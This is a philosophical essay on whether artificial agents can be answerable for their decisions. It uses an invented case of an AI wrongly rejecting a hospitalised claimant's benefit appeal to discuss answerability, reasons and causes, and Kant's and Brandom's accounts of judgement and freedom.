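# Whether artificial agents can answer for their judgements and actions

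## What it means to answer for a judgement or an action

To answer for a judgement or an action is to be open to requests for one's reasons, and to have to defend, revise or withdraw what one judged or did if those reasons do not hold up. Philosophers call this answerability. Adults are answerable for most of what they believe and do, but a roof tile is not answerable for falling on a passer-by. In the 1780s, Immanuel Kant held that answerability sets judgements and actions apart from all other events. Governments and companies now hand decisions to artificial agents, which are computer systems that take in information, pursue goals and act on the world without a person directing each step. It is an open question whether these systems can answer for anything or only cause things.

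In an invented case, a government department refuses a woman's claim for a disability benefit, and she has thirty days to appeal. On day twelve an ambulance takes her to hospital, where she stays until day forty-five. Her appeal reaches the department on day fifty-one with her discharge letter attached. The rules allow a late appeal if the claimant could not reasonably have sent it in time. The artificial agent that handles these appeals compares the dates, rejects hers and sends her a letter giving the ground as "no good reason for the delay". No official reads the letter before it goes out.

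She asks why the agent refused her appeal. Suppose the engineers give her a complete and accurate explanation, covering the wording of the agent's instructions, the data behind its training and the arithmetic that ran when it processed her file. This would still not answer her question. She wants to know the reasons in favour of the refusal, so that she can reply that she spent thirty-three days on a ward and that the rule on late appeals exists for people in her position. She can check the engineers' explanation for accuracy, but it gives her no justification to argue against, and nobody would be obliged to take the refusal back if she raised a good objection.

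An official could read the file and either defend the refusal or overturn it. That would give the claimant a real remedy, but the official would be answering for a new judgement of his own, and it would remain unclear whether the agent had ever made one. Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, uses the question "Why are you so short?" to distinguish the two kinds of "why". It is at most a request for an explanation, because no one can justify their height.

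### Causing, being liable, being responsible

In everyday use, "responsible" has several meanings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes them using the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison through a laboratory. In one version, a fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. In another, she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose. She causes the deaths in both versions but is morally responsible for them only in the second. She also has what the chapter calls role responsibility, meaning the duties of her job, such as checking the tubes for cracks.

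The artificial agent is a cause of the refusal, but so are the company that trained it, the official who wrote its instructions and the illness that put the claimant in hospital. Legal liability is a separate question about who must pay, put things right or undergo a penalty, and the department can be liable without any finding that someone judged badly. A tribunal could order the department to hear the appeal without expressing a view about the agent. Smith also treats the conditions for legal punishment as part of a distinct, legal conception of responsibility.

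Moral responsibility is the relation to one's own conduct that makes praise or blame appropriate. Most recent work, beginning with Gary Watson's 1996 article "Two Faces of Responsibility", divides it further into attributability and accountability. An action is attributable to someone, as Neil Levy puts it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, when it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. Accountability concerns whether others may fairly make demands of her and treat her worse for failing to meet them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Watson thought that accountability raised a question of fairness that attributability did not. A cruel act may show that a man is cruel however he came to be so, but a wretched upbringing might still make it unfair to punish him for the act.

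Answerability, the third sense, comes from T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, which tied responsibility to attitudes that are sensitive to a person's judgement about reasons. Smith developed the idea, holding that to be morally responsible for something is to be open in principle to demands to justify it. On her account, people are answerable for whatever reflects their evaluative judgements, including beliefs, fears, omissions and even what they fail to notice, as well as deliberate acts. A person can be answerable even if nobody is in a position to demand a justification, and even if she never consciously thought about her reasons or cannot remember them, as long as she had reasons and others can reasonably expect her to defend them. Being answerable does not imply being at fault, since she may have a good justification.

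Suppose a human clerk in the agent's place reads the discharge letter and refuses the appeal anyway, because he thinks people exaggerate their illnesses. The refusal is attributable to him, and a colleague could call him callous for it without ever speaking to him. He is answerable, because the claimant can ask why he discounted the letter and he owes her a reply. He is also accountable, because she may fairly resent him and the department may discipline him. If the scanner had lost the letter and he had never seen it, he would still have to answer for the refusal, but he would have a decent answer, and most of the blame would fall away. Philosophers call this an excuse. A six-year-old at the same desk would not need an excuse. She would be exempt, because nobody could sensibly demand a justification from her in the first place. The doubt about artificial agents is likewise about whether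 they can owe an answer at all.

Attributability is the easiest of the three senses to imagine in an artificial agent. If the agent turns down hospital cases across hundreds of files, however the claimants word their letters, then the refusal reflects a stable leaning in the system rather than one misread date. It is much less clear whether such a leaning amounts to valuing anything. To be answerable, the agent would have to be a proper recipient of the claimant's objection and be bound to meet it, which takes more than producing a paragraph that resembles a reply. Accountability would mean that she could fairly blame the agent or call for sanctions against it, which strikes many people as absurd.

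### One kind of moral responsibility or three

David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that the three are distinct kinds of responsibility. One of his cases is a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her love reveals something deep about her, so it is attributable to her. But Shoemaker thinks that it rests on no judgement she could defend, and that asking her to justify it would be pointless.

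Smith's reply to Shoemaker, which has the same main title as his article, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She suggests that the mother does have reasons. A woman who gave the boy up at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel this way, so the shared history must be among the mother's reasons. Smith admits that she cannot prove this. Her better argument concerns obsessive-compulsive disorder, which explains a great deal about how a sufferer lives and so ought, by Shoemaker's test, to be attributable to her. Yet we do not call someone a coward for staying indoors out of a compulsive fear of contamination, and anyone who had done so would take it back on learning of the illness. When we call someone a coward, then, we seem to assume that she can answer for her conduct.

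Shoemaker and Smith also disagree about accountability. In one story, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, though she dislikes them and has dropped hints for years, and she quietly gives up on him. In another, she discovers his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker finds George answerable in the first story and accountable in the second. Smith changes the first story so that Martha loses patience and tells George, with resentment, how she feels about the carnations. Smith argues that George cannot have acquired a new kind of responsibility, because he is the same man doing the same thing. On this view, the stories differ in how serious his failing is and how Martha reacts to it.

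Smith seems right about George, but George is an adult with all the relevant capacities, so his case can't show that those capacities always occur together. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of Shoemaker's later book of that name, Shoemaker ties attributability to assessing someone's character, answerability to assessing their judgement, and accountability to assessing their regard for others. Someone on the margins may then be responsible in one way and not in another, and an artificial agent would be a marginal case. On Smith's view, granting that the agent is answerable for the refusal means granting that it is open to moral criticism if the refusal broke a moral norm. On Shoemaker's view, one can grant a good deal less. Keeping the three terms separate prevents confusion if Smith is wrong and does little harm if she is right.

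### Reasons and causes

A demand for justification is a demand for reasons, and "reason" is also ambiguous. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of believing or doing something. The claimant's stay in hospital counts in favour of accepting her appeal. The eleven free days she had before she fell ill count slightly against it, as does the need for decisions to become final at some point. What the decider ought to do depends on the balance of these reasons. Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, so the hospital stay favoured acceptance whether or not anyone opened the discharge letter. But some hold that a fact bears on what the decider ought to do only if he is able to know it.

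A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone believed or acted. It may or may not also be a normative reason, which is a consideration that helps justify the belief or action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and may also be her motivating reason. If she is corrupt, her motivating reason may instead be that the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which does not justify introducing it.

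Some reasons merely explain an action. Othello kills Desdemona because of her supposed infidelity. She has been faithful, so nothing favours the killing even on his own terms, but his belief that she was unfaithful explains it. Likewise, if the clerk refuses the appeal because he wrongly thinks the discharge letter is a forgery, the supposed forgery is his motivating reason and his belief in it explains the refusal, but no reason supports the refusal.

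There are plenty of explanations for the artificial agent's decision, and the normative reasons are the same as they would be for any decider. The hard question is whether the agent had any motivating reason. Its letter gives a ground for the refusal, but that ground might have had no part in producing it. The same doubt applies to people. Smith discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who has argued that people often make up justifications for their moral attitudes afterwards.

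A cause brings something about and a reason counts in favour of it, but a reason can also be a cause. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers believed that reasons for action could not be causes when Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963. Davidson's argument against them can be applied to the clerk. Suppose he knows that the appeal is late and also remembers that the claimant was once rude to him. Either consideration would make sense of a refusal, yet he may have refused for only one of them. That one seems to be his reason because it actually moved him. Most philosophers have since given up Davidson's further claim that a reason is a state of mind, a desire paired with a belief, because people who deliberate think about dates and documents and seldom about their own beliefs. His point about causes has kept more support. If that point is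 right, a complete causal history of an artificial agent's refusal would not show that the agent had no reason for it, just as a complete history of the clerk's neurons would not show that he had none.

This raises the old problem of free will, which Neil Levy's *Free Will* (2024) describes as the control over actions and decisions that agents need in order to deserve blame or praise for them. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think free will or responsibility can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out the two main arguments for incompatibilism: if only one future is possible, then nobody could have done otherwise, and if the conditions that guarantee an act existed before the agent was born, then she is not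 its ultimate source. Early compatibilists replied that "she could have done otherwise" means only that she would have done otherwise had she wanted to. This reply fails for a girl who picks a black puppy over a blond one because she is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. She would have picked the blond one had she wanted to, but she could not have wanted to, so she could not have done otherwise. Many later compatibilists deny that responsibility requires alternatives, and most deny that it requires being an ultimate source. If determinism holds everywhere, incompatibilism implies that neither the clerk nor the machine is responsible. Incompatibilists can use their view to distinguish the two only if they think human choices are not determined.

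### What a present artificial agent is made of

The agent in the example is invented, but its parts are ordinary. Its main part is a language model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often many billions. Given some text, the function assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating these steps to build sentences. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same file could get a different result on a second run, though engineers can remove most of that variation.

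Developers train the model in stages. They first run it over an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting its numerical values so that it gives a higher probability to the piece of text that actually came next. Then they have it write answers or attempt tasks, and they score the results, partly with human raters and partly with other models or automatic checks. They adjust the values again to make the kinds of output that earned high scores, or rewards, more likely. No programmer needs to write anything about hospitals. If the model leans one way or the other on hospital stays, that comes from this training or from the text it is given.

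After training, the model's parameters normally stay fixed, and the model receives anything specific to the department as text. The instructions set out the agent's task and the rules on late appeals. The agent's memory is the text the model can take in at one time, plus notes and case records that other software stores and retrieves. Its tools are programs that the model can trigger by writing a request in an agreed format: one opens the claimant's file, another counts the days between two dates, and another sends the letter. A simple software loop runs each tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again until it produces a decision. Many models also write out intermediate steps before the final answer. For this appeal, those steps might include the count of fifty-one days, a mention of the discharge letter and a sentence setting the letter aside.

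Some philosophers would object to calling this an agent. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that current AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. It says that language models rely on static data, react to prompts and cannot adapt to new contexts. That description fits a language model on its own better than a system with memory and tools, which can find that a page is missing from a file, request it and change course when it arrives. The paper's other objection, that the system's goals come from outside, is harder to answer, since the department chose the task and the developers chose what to reward. The paper does allow that a future system could have a limited form of moral agency, possibly without consciousness.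 The word "agent" here describes only what the system does, and leaves open whether it has agency in the paper's more demanding sense.

No component in this inventory is labelled "judgement", but no part of a brain is either. Examining the parts more closely will not show whether the agent has to defend its refusal unless one already knows what to look for. The usual candidates are the abilities to commit oneself under rules, to choose, to respond to reasons, to understand what morality requires, to act in a way that is one's own and to reply to other people's objections. People disagree about which of these abilities a thing needs to be answerable for its judgements and actions, whether any of them depends on something that nature or engineering cannot supply, and whether a thing that people have built could have them.

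## Kant on judging as something we are responsible for

Most later talk of committing oneself under rules derives from the account of judgement Kant gave in the second edition of *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787). His stated topic was how thoughts come to be about objects, not responsibility, but his answer depended on what a thinker has to do to judge.

### How a judgement comes about

Suppose a clerk opens the hospital patient's appeal file. He sees marks on paper: a date stamp, a hospital letterhead, a column of figures. Kant calls what the senses supply "intuitions". They reach the clerk whether he wants them or not, before he has thought about them. To think about them he needs concepts, which Kant treats as rules for putting representations together. A clerk who has the concept of a late appeal knows to compare the arrival date with the deadline.

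Kant argues that the senses can never supply this combination. The clerk may see both the date stamp and the deadline, but their relation is not another mark on the page, so he has to combine them himself. Kant assigns this work to the understanding and calls the mind's own activity in doing it "spontaneity", as opposed to its being affected from outside.

Combination also needs a single thinker. Three clerks who never speak to one another might each know one fact about a case. One knows that the deadline was day thirty, another that the appeal arrived on day fifty-one, and the third that the claimant was in hospital from day twelve to day forty-five. None of them can judge that the appeal was late and that illness explains it, because that requires one person to have all three thoughts together. Kant says that it must be possible for the "I think" to accompany all my representations, because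 a representation that I could never think of as mine would be nothing to me. A clerk need not add "I think" to every date he reads, but he must be able to. When many representations are held together as the thoughts of one thinker, they have what Kant calls the unity of apperception.

David Hume looked inward and reported finding no lasting self among his perceptions. According to Browning (2022), in *The Pittsburgh Kantians*, Kant replies that Hume was looking in the wrong place, because the self is the activity of uniting one's mental states rather than one of them. On Kant's view, I can recognise myself as the same thinker throughout my thoughts only because I have combined them.

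The logicians of Kant's day defined a judgement as the representation of a relation between two concepts. Kant complained that this definition left out "if" and "either-or" judgements, which relate whole judgements to each other, and that it never explained what the relation was. His own explanation starts by contrasting judgement with association. Someone who has lifted many stones comes to expect a feeling of weight whenever he lifts one. That habit entitles him to report that he feels weight when he holds up a body. If he says that the body is heavy, he claims that body and weight belong together in the object, whatever state he is in, and no amount of repetition entitles him to that claim. Kant thinks the word "is" marks the difference.

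After years of feeble excuses, the clerk may think of the word "excuse" when he sees a late date stamp. A colleague who once missed a deadline through illness might think of hospitals instead. These associations are only facts about the people who have them, and are neither correct nor incorrect. But if the clerk judges that this claimant had no good reason for the delay, his judgement is about her, and it is wrong if she had one. Kant calls such a judgement objectively valid, which, as Browning points out, means that it can be right or wrong about its object, not that it is true. One might suspect that an artificial agent only ever associates, since its model learned which pieces of text tend to follow which.

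Kant adds that we use certain concepts in every judgement about objects. He calls them categories, and cause is one of them. To perceive water freezing, I must take the liquid state to come before the solid one, and Kant argues that in doing so I already treat the change as falling under some law of cause and effect. He holds that the categories come from the understanding itself and that we could not learn them from experience, because without them we would have no experience of objects.

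### Brandom on what a judge takes on

Robert Brandom and other philosophers associated with Pittsburgh read these pages as an account of how one ought to judge. They follow Wilfrid Sellars, who held that to call a state knowledge is to place it among reasons and justifications rather than to describe it. In *Kantian Lessons about Mind, Meaning, and Rationality*, Brandom (2006) takes Kant's deepest idea to be that we are responsible in a distinctive way for our judgements and intentional actions. On this reading, judgements and intentional actions need not involve any special kind of mental process. To judge is to commit oneself to a claim, to whatever follows from it, and to rejecting whatever conflicts with it.

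Part of the case for Kant's view that we are responsible for our judgements comes from conditional sentences. A clerk who says "If this letter is genuine, she has a good excuse" applies the term "genuine" to the letter without claiming that the letter is genuine. Judging must therefore involve more than applying a general term to a particular thing, which is all that an older tradition took it to be. The clerk judges that the letter is genuine only when he also endorses that claim, and Brandom explains endorsing as taking responsibility.

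In *PreHegelian Stages in the History of Normativity*, Brandom says that a person who makes a judgement is responsible for three tasks: giving up commitments incompatible with it, acknowledging its consequences, and having reasons for it.

He has to remove incompatible commitments. He has accepted that the discharge letter is genuine, and he knows that the rules excuse anyone who could not reasonably have appealed in time. If he also believes that nobody can reasonably be expected to write an appeal from a hospital bed, and that she had no reasonable chance to send one before she fell ill, then together these beliefs are incompatible with the refusal. He could decide that the letter is forged, that patients can reasonably be expected to write appeals from hospital, or that she should have appealed earlier, or he could withdraw the refusal. Consistency requires him to change something but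 does not determine what.

He has to draw consequences, including ones he hadn't thought of. If he upholds the refusal on the grounds that she had eleven free days before the ambulance came and should have used them, it follows that anyone who falls ill on day twelve has already had a fair chance to appeal. For those people, the thirty-day limit is really eleven days. He is committed to that result even if he dislikes it, and if he can't accept it, he has to give up the argument.

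He must also have reasons that count in favour of the verdict, such as evidence that she was dealing with other correspondence from the ward. The letter's phrase "no good reason for the delay" is not such a reason, because it only restates the verdict. A clerk who refused appeals by tossing a coin would sometimes be right, but he would fail at this task every time, because he would have no reasons for refusing them.

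People remain responsible for a task even when they fail at it. Brandom says that we are rational beings because our reasons are always open to assessment, even when we reason badly. A clerk whose thinking is muddled therefore still makes judgements. Consistent output alone would not mean that something makes judgements, since it might produce that output without being obliged to.

On this reading, Kant's "I think" marks who is responsible for a judgement. In Brandom's example, if I am committed to an animal being a fox, I should not also commit myself to its being a rabbit, but my commitment doesn't restrict yours. If one clerk believes that the claimant was in hospital on day twenty and another believes that she was at home, they disagree, and one of them is mistaken. If a single clerk believes both, he has to correct something even before anyone checks the hospital's records. The unity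 of apperception is then a matter of which commitments one person has to answer for together.

Brandom uses the same idea to explain how judgements come to be about objects. "A is a dog" conflicts with "A is a fox", but not with "B is a fox", so treating two claims as conflicting means treating them as claims about the same thing. The clerk who sees a conflict between "in hospital on day twenty" and "at home on day twenty" is treating both entries as claims about the same woman.

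### Our grip on concepts and their grip on us

According to Brandom, Kant broke with René Descartes by asking a different question about concepts. Descartes asked whether we grasp our concepts clearly and distinctly, while Kant asked how using a concept can bind us. A follower of Descartes would ask whether the clerk has a clear idea of a reasonable opportunity to appeal. Brandom's Kant would ask how using that idea in a refusal obliged the clerk to explain to the claimant when she had that opportunity.

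Descartes separated minds from bodies as two kinds of stuff. Kant, as Brandom reads him, instead separates those who can be assessed for what they judge and do from everything else, and leaves open what either is made of. An iron pipe rusts in wet surroundings but not in dry ones, so in a minimal sense it sorts them, but nobody can fault it for sorting them wrongly.

For a concept to bind the person who uses it, its content can't be up to that person. Brandom holds that I decide whether to make a claim but not what it commits me to. *Responsibility and the Unity of Self* (Graves 2020) discusses one of his stock examples, the claim that a coin is copper. Anyone who makes this claim is committed to the coin's melting at 1084°C and may not also call it an electrical insulator, even if he knows no metallurgy. If the speaker could decide these things for himself, whatever seemed right to him would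 be right, and he would not have bound himself to anything. Brandom thinks Kant never properly explained where the contents of ordinary concepts come from, and looks to social practice for the answer.

### Whether this is Kant's view or Brandom's

Where Kant sets out the unity of apperception and defines judgement, he describes what must be true for representations to belong to one thinker. He does not say there that we are responsible for our judgements, or compare a thinker to someone bound by a promise. Brandom acknowledges that the lessons he draws are often not ones Kant himself emphasised, and says that one should look at what Kant does more than at what Kant says he is doing. Browning summarises the Pittsburgh reading sympathetically, but does not claim that it is genuine Kant either.

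Kant does nevertheless say some of what Brandom needs. He calls combination an act that only the subject can perform, and his contrast between association and judgement gives judgements a standard they can fail to meet. Having such a standard is not enough for responsibility, because a thermometer reading can also be wrong, and a thermometer has no obligation to explain its reading. Kant's lectures on logic go further. Tolley (2006) quotes the handbook published from them in 1800, in which Kant says that logic is about how we ought to think, not how we do think. And in a student's notes from the early 1770s, Kant says outright that we can blame a person for a false belief if he is responsible for having rejected the grounds that would have corrected it.

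Kant believed that people can be responsible for what they hold true. Brandom draws on Kant to make a stronger claim of his own, that responsibility is what makes something a judgement. One can blame a driver for a bad turn without thinking that blame is part of what turning a car is, and Kant's remark about false beliefs is compatible with thinking of judging in the same way.

Muntaabski (2025), in *Brandom and Kant on the normativity of concepts and rules*, objects that Brandom overlooks the purpose of combining representations. Brandom writes as if a person already had experiences and then had to make her beliefs about them consistent. For Kant, combining representations is what makes conscious experience possible, so it cannot be a task we take up after having an experience. This seems to be the most serious difficulty for Brandom's reading, because a person can neglect a duty but could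 not fail to combine representations and still have experiences. People hold inconsistent beliefs every day and remain single thinkers, so the unity that Kant says we must have cannot simply be the consistency that Brandom says we ought to have.

A defender of Brandom can accept the distinction and still connect its two sides. The clerk is at fault for holding both beliefs about day twenty only because both beliefs are his. On this account, Kant's unity makes a person subject to the demand for consistency, a demand the person can still fail to meet. Kant does not say this, but it fits what he says and preserves most of what is useful in Brandom's three tasks.

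Muntaabski also disputes Brandom's claim that Kant took rules to work like written instructions, which a thinker must grasp before following them. Brandom objects to this view with an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. On this argument, if I need an instruction to apply a rule, I need another instruction to apply the first one, and so on without end. Brandom proposes instead that rules can be implicit in what people do. But Kant compared the rules of the understanding to grammar, which people follow in speaking without being aware of it. If Muntaabski is right, Brandom has misdescribed Kant on a point where he and Kant nearly agree, but there can still be a right and a wrong way to judge. Muntaabski does not rule out that Kant made a normative turn of some kind.

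In *Reason in the Structure of the Self*, Adrian Piper denies that Brandom can claim Kant's authority for his programme of explaining content through inference, and disputes the claim that Kant made the whole judgement the basic unit of awareness. Piper also argues that treating necessity as conformity to a rule leads to a regress. Some rules, such as one requiring accounting offices to be transparent, have no special necessity. If other rules do have it, their necessity would have to come from conforming to a further rule, and that rule's necessity from another.

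Graves also objects that keeping one's commitments consistent is too weak a demand, which would matter even if Brandom had Kant exactly right. A man who borrows money on a false promise can be perfectly consistent and still do wrong. A clerk who assumed that every discharge letter was forged could likewise refuse every hospital case without contradicting himself. For Kant, the categories, and in matters of conduct the moral law, limit what a person may commit himself to before he starts making his commitments consistent. Brandom replies with the example of the copper coin. The clerk does not get to decide what counts as evidence of forgery, so his assumption commits him to claims about paper, signatures and hospital records that other people can show to be false. Graves accepts this for claims about objects but doubts that it explains moral obligation. The doubt seems fair, since the borrower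 may have every fact right, including the fact that he is lying.

Kant also faces a puzzle that doesn't depend on Brandom. He appears to say both that we are responsible for what we hold true and that we have no direct voluntary control over it. The clerk can't make himself believe that the discharge letter is a forgery just by deciding to. Cohen (2013), in *Kant on doxastic voluntarism and its implications for epistemic responsibility*, argues that indirect control is enough, because we influence what we believe through how we use our capacity to judge and which principles we follow in forming beliefs, and we control both. On her view, the clerk who finds himself convinced that the claimant had no excuse is responsible because he could have adopted a better rule for weighing medical evidence, or reread the letter before he made up his mind. *Room for responsibility* argues instead that Kant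 is committed, despite first impressions, to direct voluntary control over most of what we hold true.

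## Kant on freedom and why he placed it outside nature

If a clerk is to blame for refusing an appeal, it seems he must have been able to accept it. Kant agreed, but he also believed that every event in nature, which would include the refusal, follows from earlier events according to fixed laws. In *The Antinomy of Pure Reason*, a chapter of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he tried to show that the two beliefs are consistent.

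### The case for a first cause and the case against

Kant sets out four antinomies, which are pairs of opposed claims that each seem provable. The third is about freedom, meaning the power to begin a series of events without any earlier cause determining one to do so. Kant calls this transcendental freedom, or absolute spontaneity, and treats it as the proper basis for holding someone responsible for an action.

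Each side argues by assuming that the other is right and deriving an absurdity. Suppose first that natural causes are the only causes. The clerk's refusal then has a cause, such as a thought he had a moment before. That thought can't always have existed, or its effect would always have existed too. So it also came about at some time and needs an earlier cause, and so on without end. The series has no first member, so the causes of the refusal are never complete. But Kant takes the law of nature to require a sufficient cause for everything that happens. An incomplete series can't provide one, so the law contradicts itself when applied to everything, and some cause must begin a series on its own.

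If there were a free cause, nothing in the state of the world just before it acted would explain why it did. Kant holds that experience depends on the law of cause and effect, so we could never encounter such a cause in experience. If things in the world had this power, we could hardly tell waking life from dreaming. Giving free causes their own laws would not help, because a cause whose laws settled what it did would be just another part of nature.

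The argument for freedom shows at most that something started the world off. Kant extends it to ordinary actions with the example of getting up from a chair. The movement comes after other events in time, but if he gets up freely, they do not cause it, and it begins a new series of consequences. His opponent replies that if the world has always existed, it needs no first cause, and that even if there were one, it would have to be outside the world.

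In *The Thesis Argument of Kant's Third Antinomy*, Dyck reports that interpreters have disagreed about Kant's argument for freedom since at least Schopenhauer, and that critics have dismissed the most plausible reconstructions as begging the question or attacking a straw man. Someone who accepts only natural causes can object that each event has a sufficient cause in the event before it, and that the law of nature requires nothing more. This objection looks sound, but Kant's solution to the antinomy does not depend on that argument for freedom.

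### The malicious lie

Kant's solution depends on his claim that everything we meet in space and time is an appearance, meaning a thing as minds like ours experience it. This includes our own thoughts and feelings as we observe them. Things in themselves, which he also calls noumena, are outside space and time, and we can think about them but never know them. Every event among appearances has an earlier cause, but this law cannot apply to things in themselves, because nothing outside time is earlier or later than anything else.

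A person therefore has two characters, by which Kant means two laws governing how the person acts as a cause. The empirical character is the regular pattern in the person's observable conduct. If we could investigate it completely, we could predict everything the person did. The intelligible character is what the person is in himself, and the empirical character is only its appearance. The same action can then have a full set of natural causes and also a cause outside time.

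Kant illustrates this with a malicious lie that has caused confusion in society. We can trace the lie to a poor education, bad company, a natural lack of shame, thoughtlessness and the circumstances of the moment, just as we would with any natural effect. We believe these causes determined the lie, but we still blame the liar. We don't blame him for his disposition or his past. We disregard all that, as if he had begun something entirely new, because we think his reason could and should have led him to act otherwise.

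Kant also argues from the word "ought". By studying nature we can learn what has happened, is happening and will happen. Kant says that asking what ought to happen in nature makes no more sense than asking what properties a circle ought to have. Yet even if the clerk's past determined that he would refuse the appeal, he still ought to have accepted it. Kant concludes that "ought" is grounded in reason and not in any natural cause. Philosophers who do without the noumenal need another explanation of "ought".

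Kant claims to have shown only that freedom does not conflict with nature, not that it is real or even possible. According to *The Third Antinomy Resolved*, he means that neither side's claim excludes the other's, so the claim that we are free could still be necessarily false. Henry Allison (2012), in *The Third Antinomy*, describes the result as a conceptual space for an incompatibilist conception of freedom. Kant is therefore hard to classify. Like compatibilists, he thinks that an action can be both determined and free, but he has in mind the kind of freedom that incompatibilists say we need.

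### Two worlds or two ways of looking at one

Interpreters disagree about what Kant's distinction means. Sahu (2021), in *The Kantian Notion of Freedom and Autonomy of Artificial Agency*, summarises the two main positions. On the two-world reading, appearances and things in themselves are different objects, so the clerk at his desk and his noumenal self are two separate things. On the two-aspect reading, which Allison defends, there is one clerk, whom we can consider either as he appears or as he is in himself.

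Kant's wording in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) supports both a two-world reading and a two-standpoint reading. He writes that the world of understanding contains the ground of the world of sense, which suggests two worlds. But he also writes that a rational being has two standpoints from which to consider itself, and that the same thing can be subject to natural laws as an appearance and independent of them in itself.

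Neither reading makes the lie easy to understand. If the noumenal self is a separate object, we are blaming something we have never encountered, and in which nothing ever happens, for an act that happened at a particular time. If there is only one liar, it is unclear why being able to think about him without mentioning the causes of his lie should make him any freer. Sahu finds no satisfactory account of how a freedom outside nature connects with events inside it. Kant himself says that we cannot explain why an intelligible character gives rise to one empirical character and not another.

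Kant's position also has harsh consequences. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he discusses people who are so wicked from childhood, despite a good education, that others take them for born villains. He holds them fully responsible because, he argues, their conduct expresses evil principles they adopted freely. This choice is supposed to lie outside time, so they cannot have made it at any moment in their lives.

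### Turnspits and thinking automata

Kant rejected a more modest kind of freedom, which many philosophers of his time accepted, in which an action is free if its causes are inside the agent. On that view, the clerk refuses freely because he acts on his own beliefs and wishes and nobody forces him. Kant calls this a "wretched subterfuge". He points out that, in the same sense, we call a projectile's flight free because nothing pushes it along the way, and we say that a clock moves its own hands.

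Kant argues that whatever determines our actions now, whether a spring, an instinct or a chain of reasoning, came about through something earlier, and the past is no longer in our power. He applies this to ideas as well as mechanical causes, borrowing Leibniz's distinction between a material automaton, which is moved by matter, and a spiritual automaton, which is moved by ideas. If our freedom were only that of a spiritual automaton, he says, it would be no better than the freedom of a turnspit, a device that rotates roasting meat by itself once wound up.

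Kant grants that if we knew all of someone's motives and everything that could influence them, we could predict that person's conduct as reliably as an eclipse, but he maintains that the person would still be free. He also rejects the idea that people's actions lack causes in time, since that would leave them to blind chance. A language model that picks its next word partly at random is therefore no closer to Kantian freedom than one that always picks the most likely word.

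The artificial agent that rejects the hospital patient's appeal is in some ways like Kant's turnspit, though much more elaborate. Someone starts it, and it then produces a refusal through its own internal workings. But the same description fits the clerk if he is only an appearance in time. Kant distinguishes the clerk from the turnspit by something we cannot observe.

### Reason as the author of its judgements

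In the *Groundwork* Kant had tried to show that we must think of ourselves as free, and his argument covers judging as well as acting. Suppose the clerk is about to conclude that the claimant had no excuse, and he learns that a drug in his coffee is making him think so. He then has to regard the conclusion as something happening to him, not as his own judgement, and look at the evidence again. More generally, Kant claims that nobody can consciously judge while believing that something other than their own reason settles the judgement. He concludes that reason must regard itself as the author of its principles.

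The same holds for the will, because a will is reason guiding action. Kant concludes from this that a being who can act only under the idea of freedom is, in the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of the will and the highest good*, "really free in a practical respect". Such a being is bound by the same laws as if its freedom had been proved. This does not prove that the being is free, and Kant still calls freedom an idea whose objective reality is doubtful. The encyclopedia notes that the interpretation and merits of his argument remain controversial.

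Kant also noticed that he might be arguing in a circle, by assuming that we are free in order to explain how moral laws bind us and then inferring that they bind us because we are free. He responded by distinguishing two standpoints. When we think of ourselves as free, we place ourselves in the world of understanding, and when we think of ourselves as under a duty, we regard ourselves as belonging to the world of sense as well. Three years later, in *The Critique of Practical Reason*, he started instead from our awareness that the moral law binds us. He argued that this awareness entitles us to assume that we are free, although theory could show only that freedom is consistent with nature.

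The argument about judging bears on a dispute between Sellars and another American philosopher, Robert Pippin. In a 1970 address, Sellars asked whether the spontaneity that Kant finds in thinking has to be absolute. A computer has relative spontaneity, because it works through the steps by itself once something outside it has supplied the program and the data. Sellars thought that, as far as Kant's theory of knowledge goes, the thinking self might be like this. The senses would set it going, and it would then combine representations according to its own rules, as a spiritual automaton. He thought that only morality would give us grounds to claim more than relative spontaneity.

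In a 1987 article on the spontaneity of mind, Pippin replied that this leaves out what Kant means by judging. A process can lead from one state to the next as a rule requires without anyone applying the rule. To judge, the clerk has to take the discharge letter as a reason for his conclusion, and Pippin denied that a series of caused thoughts could amount to that. Adding a second mechanism to check the first would only add more caused states.

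Allison makes a similar complaint about readings of Kant that define mental states by what they do, whatever they are made of. Tobias Schlicht, in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's collection *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), quotes Allison as saying that treating cognition as elaborate information processing leaves out its "self-conscious, apperceptive character". Schlicht doubts that a physical mechanism could realise spontaneity as Kant understood it, but leaves open whether some broader naturalist account could include it.

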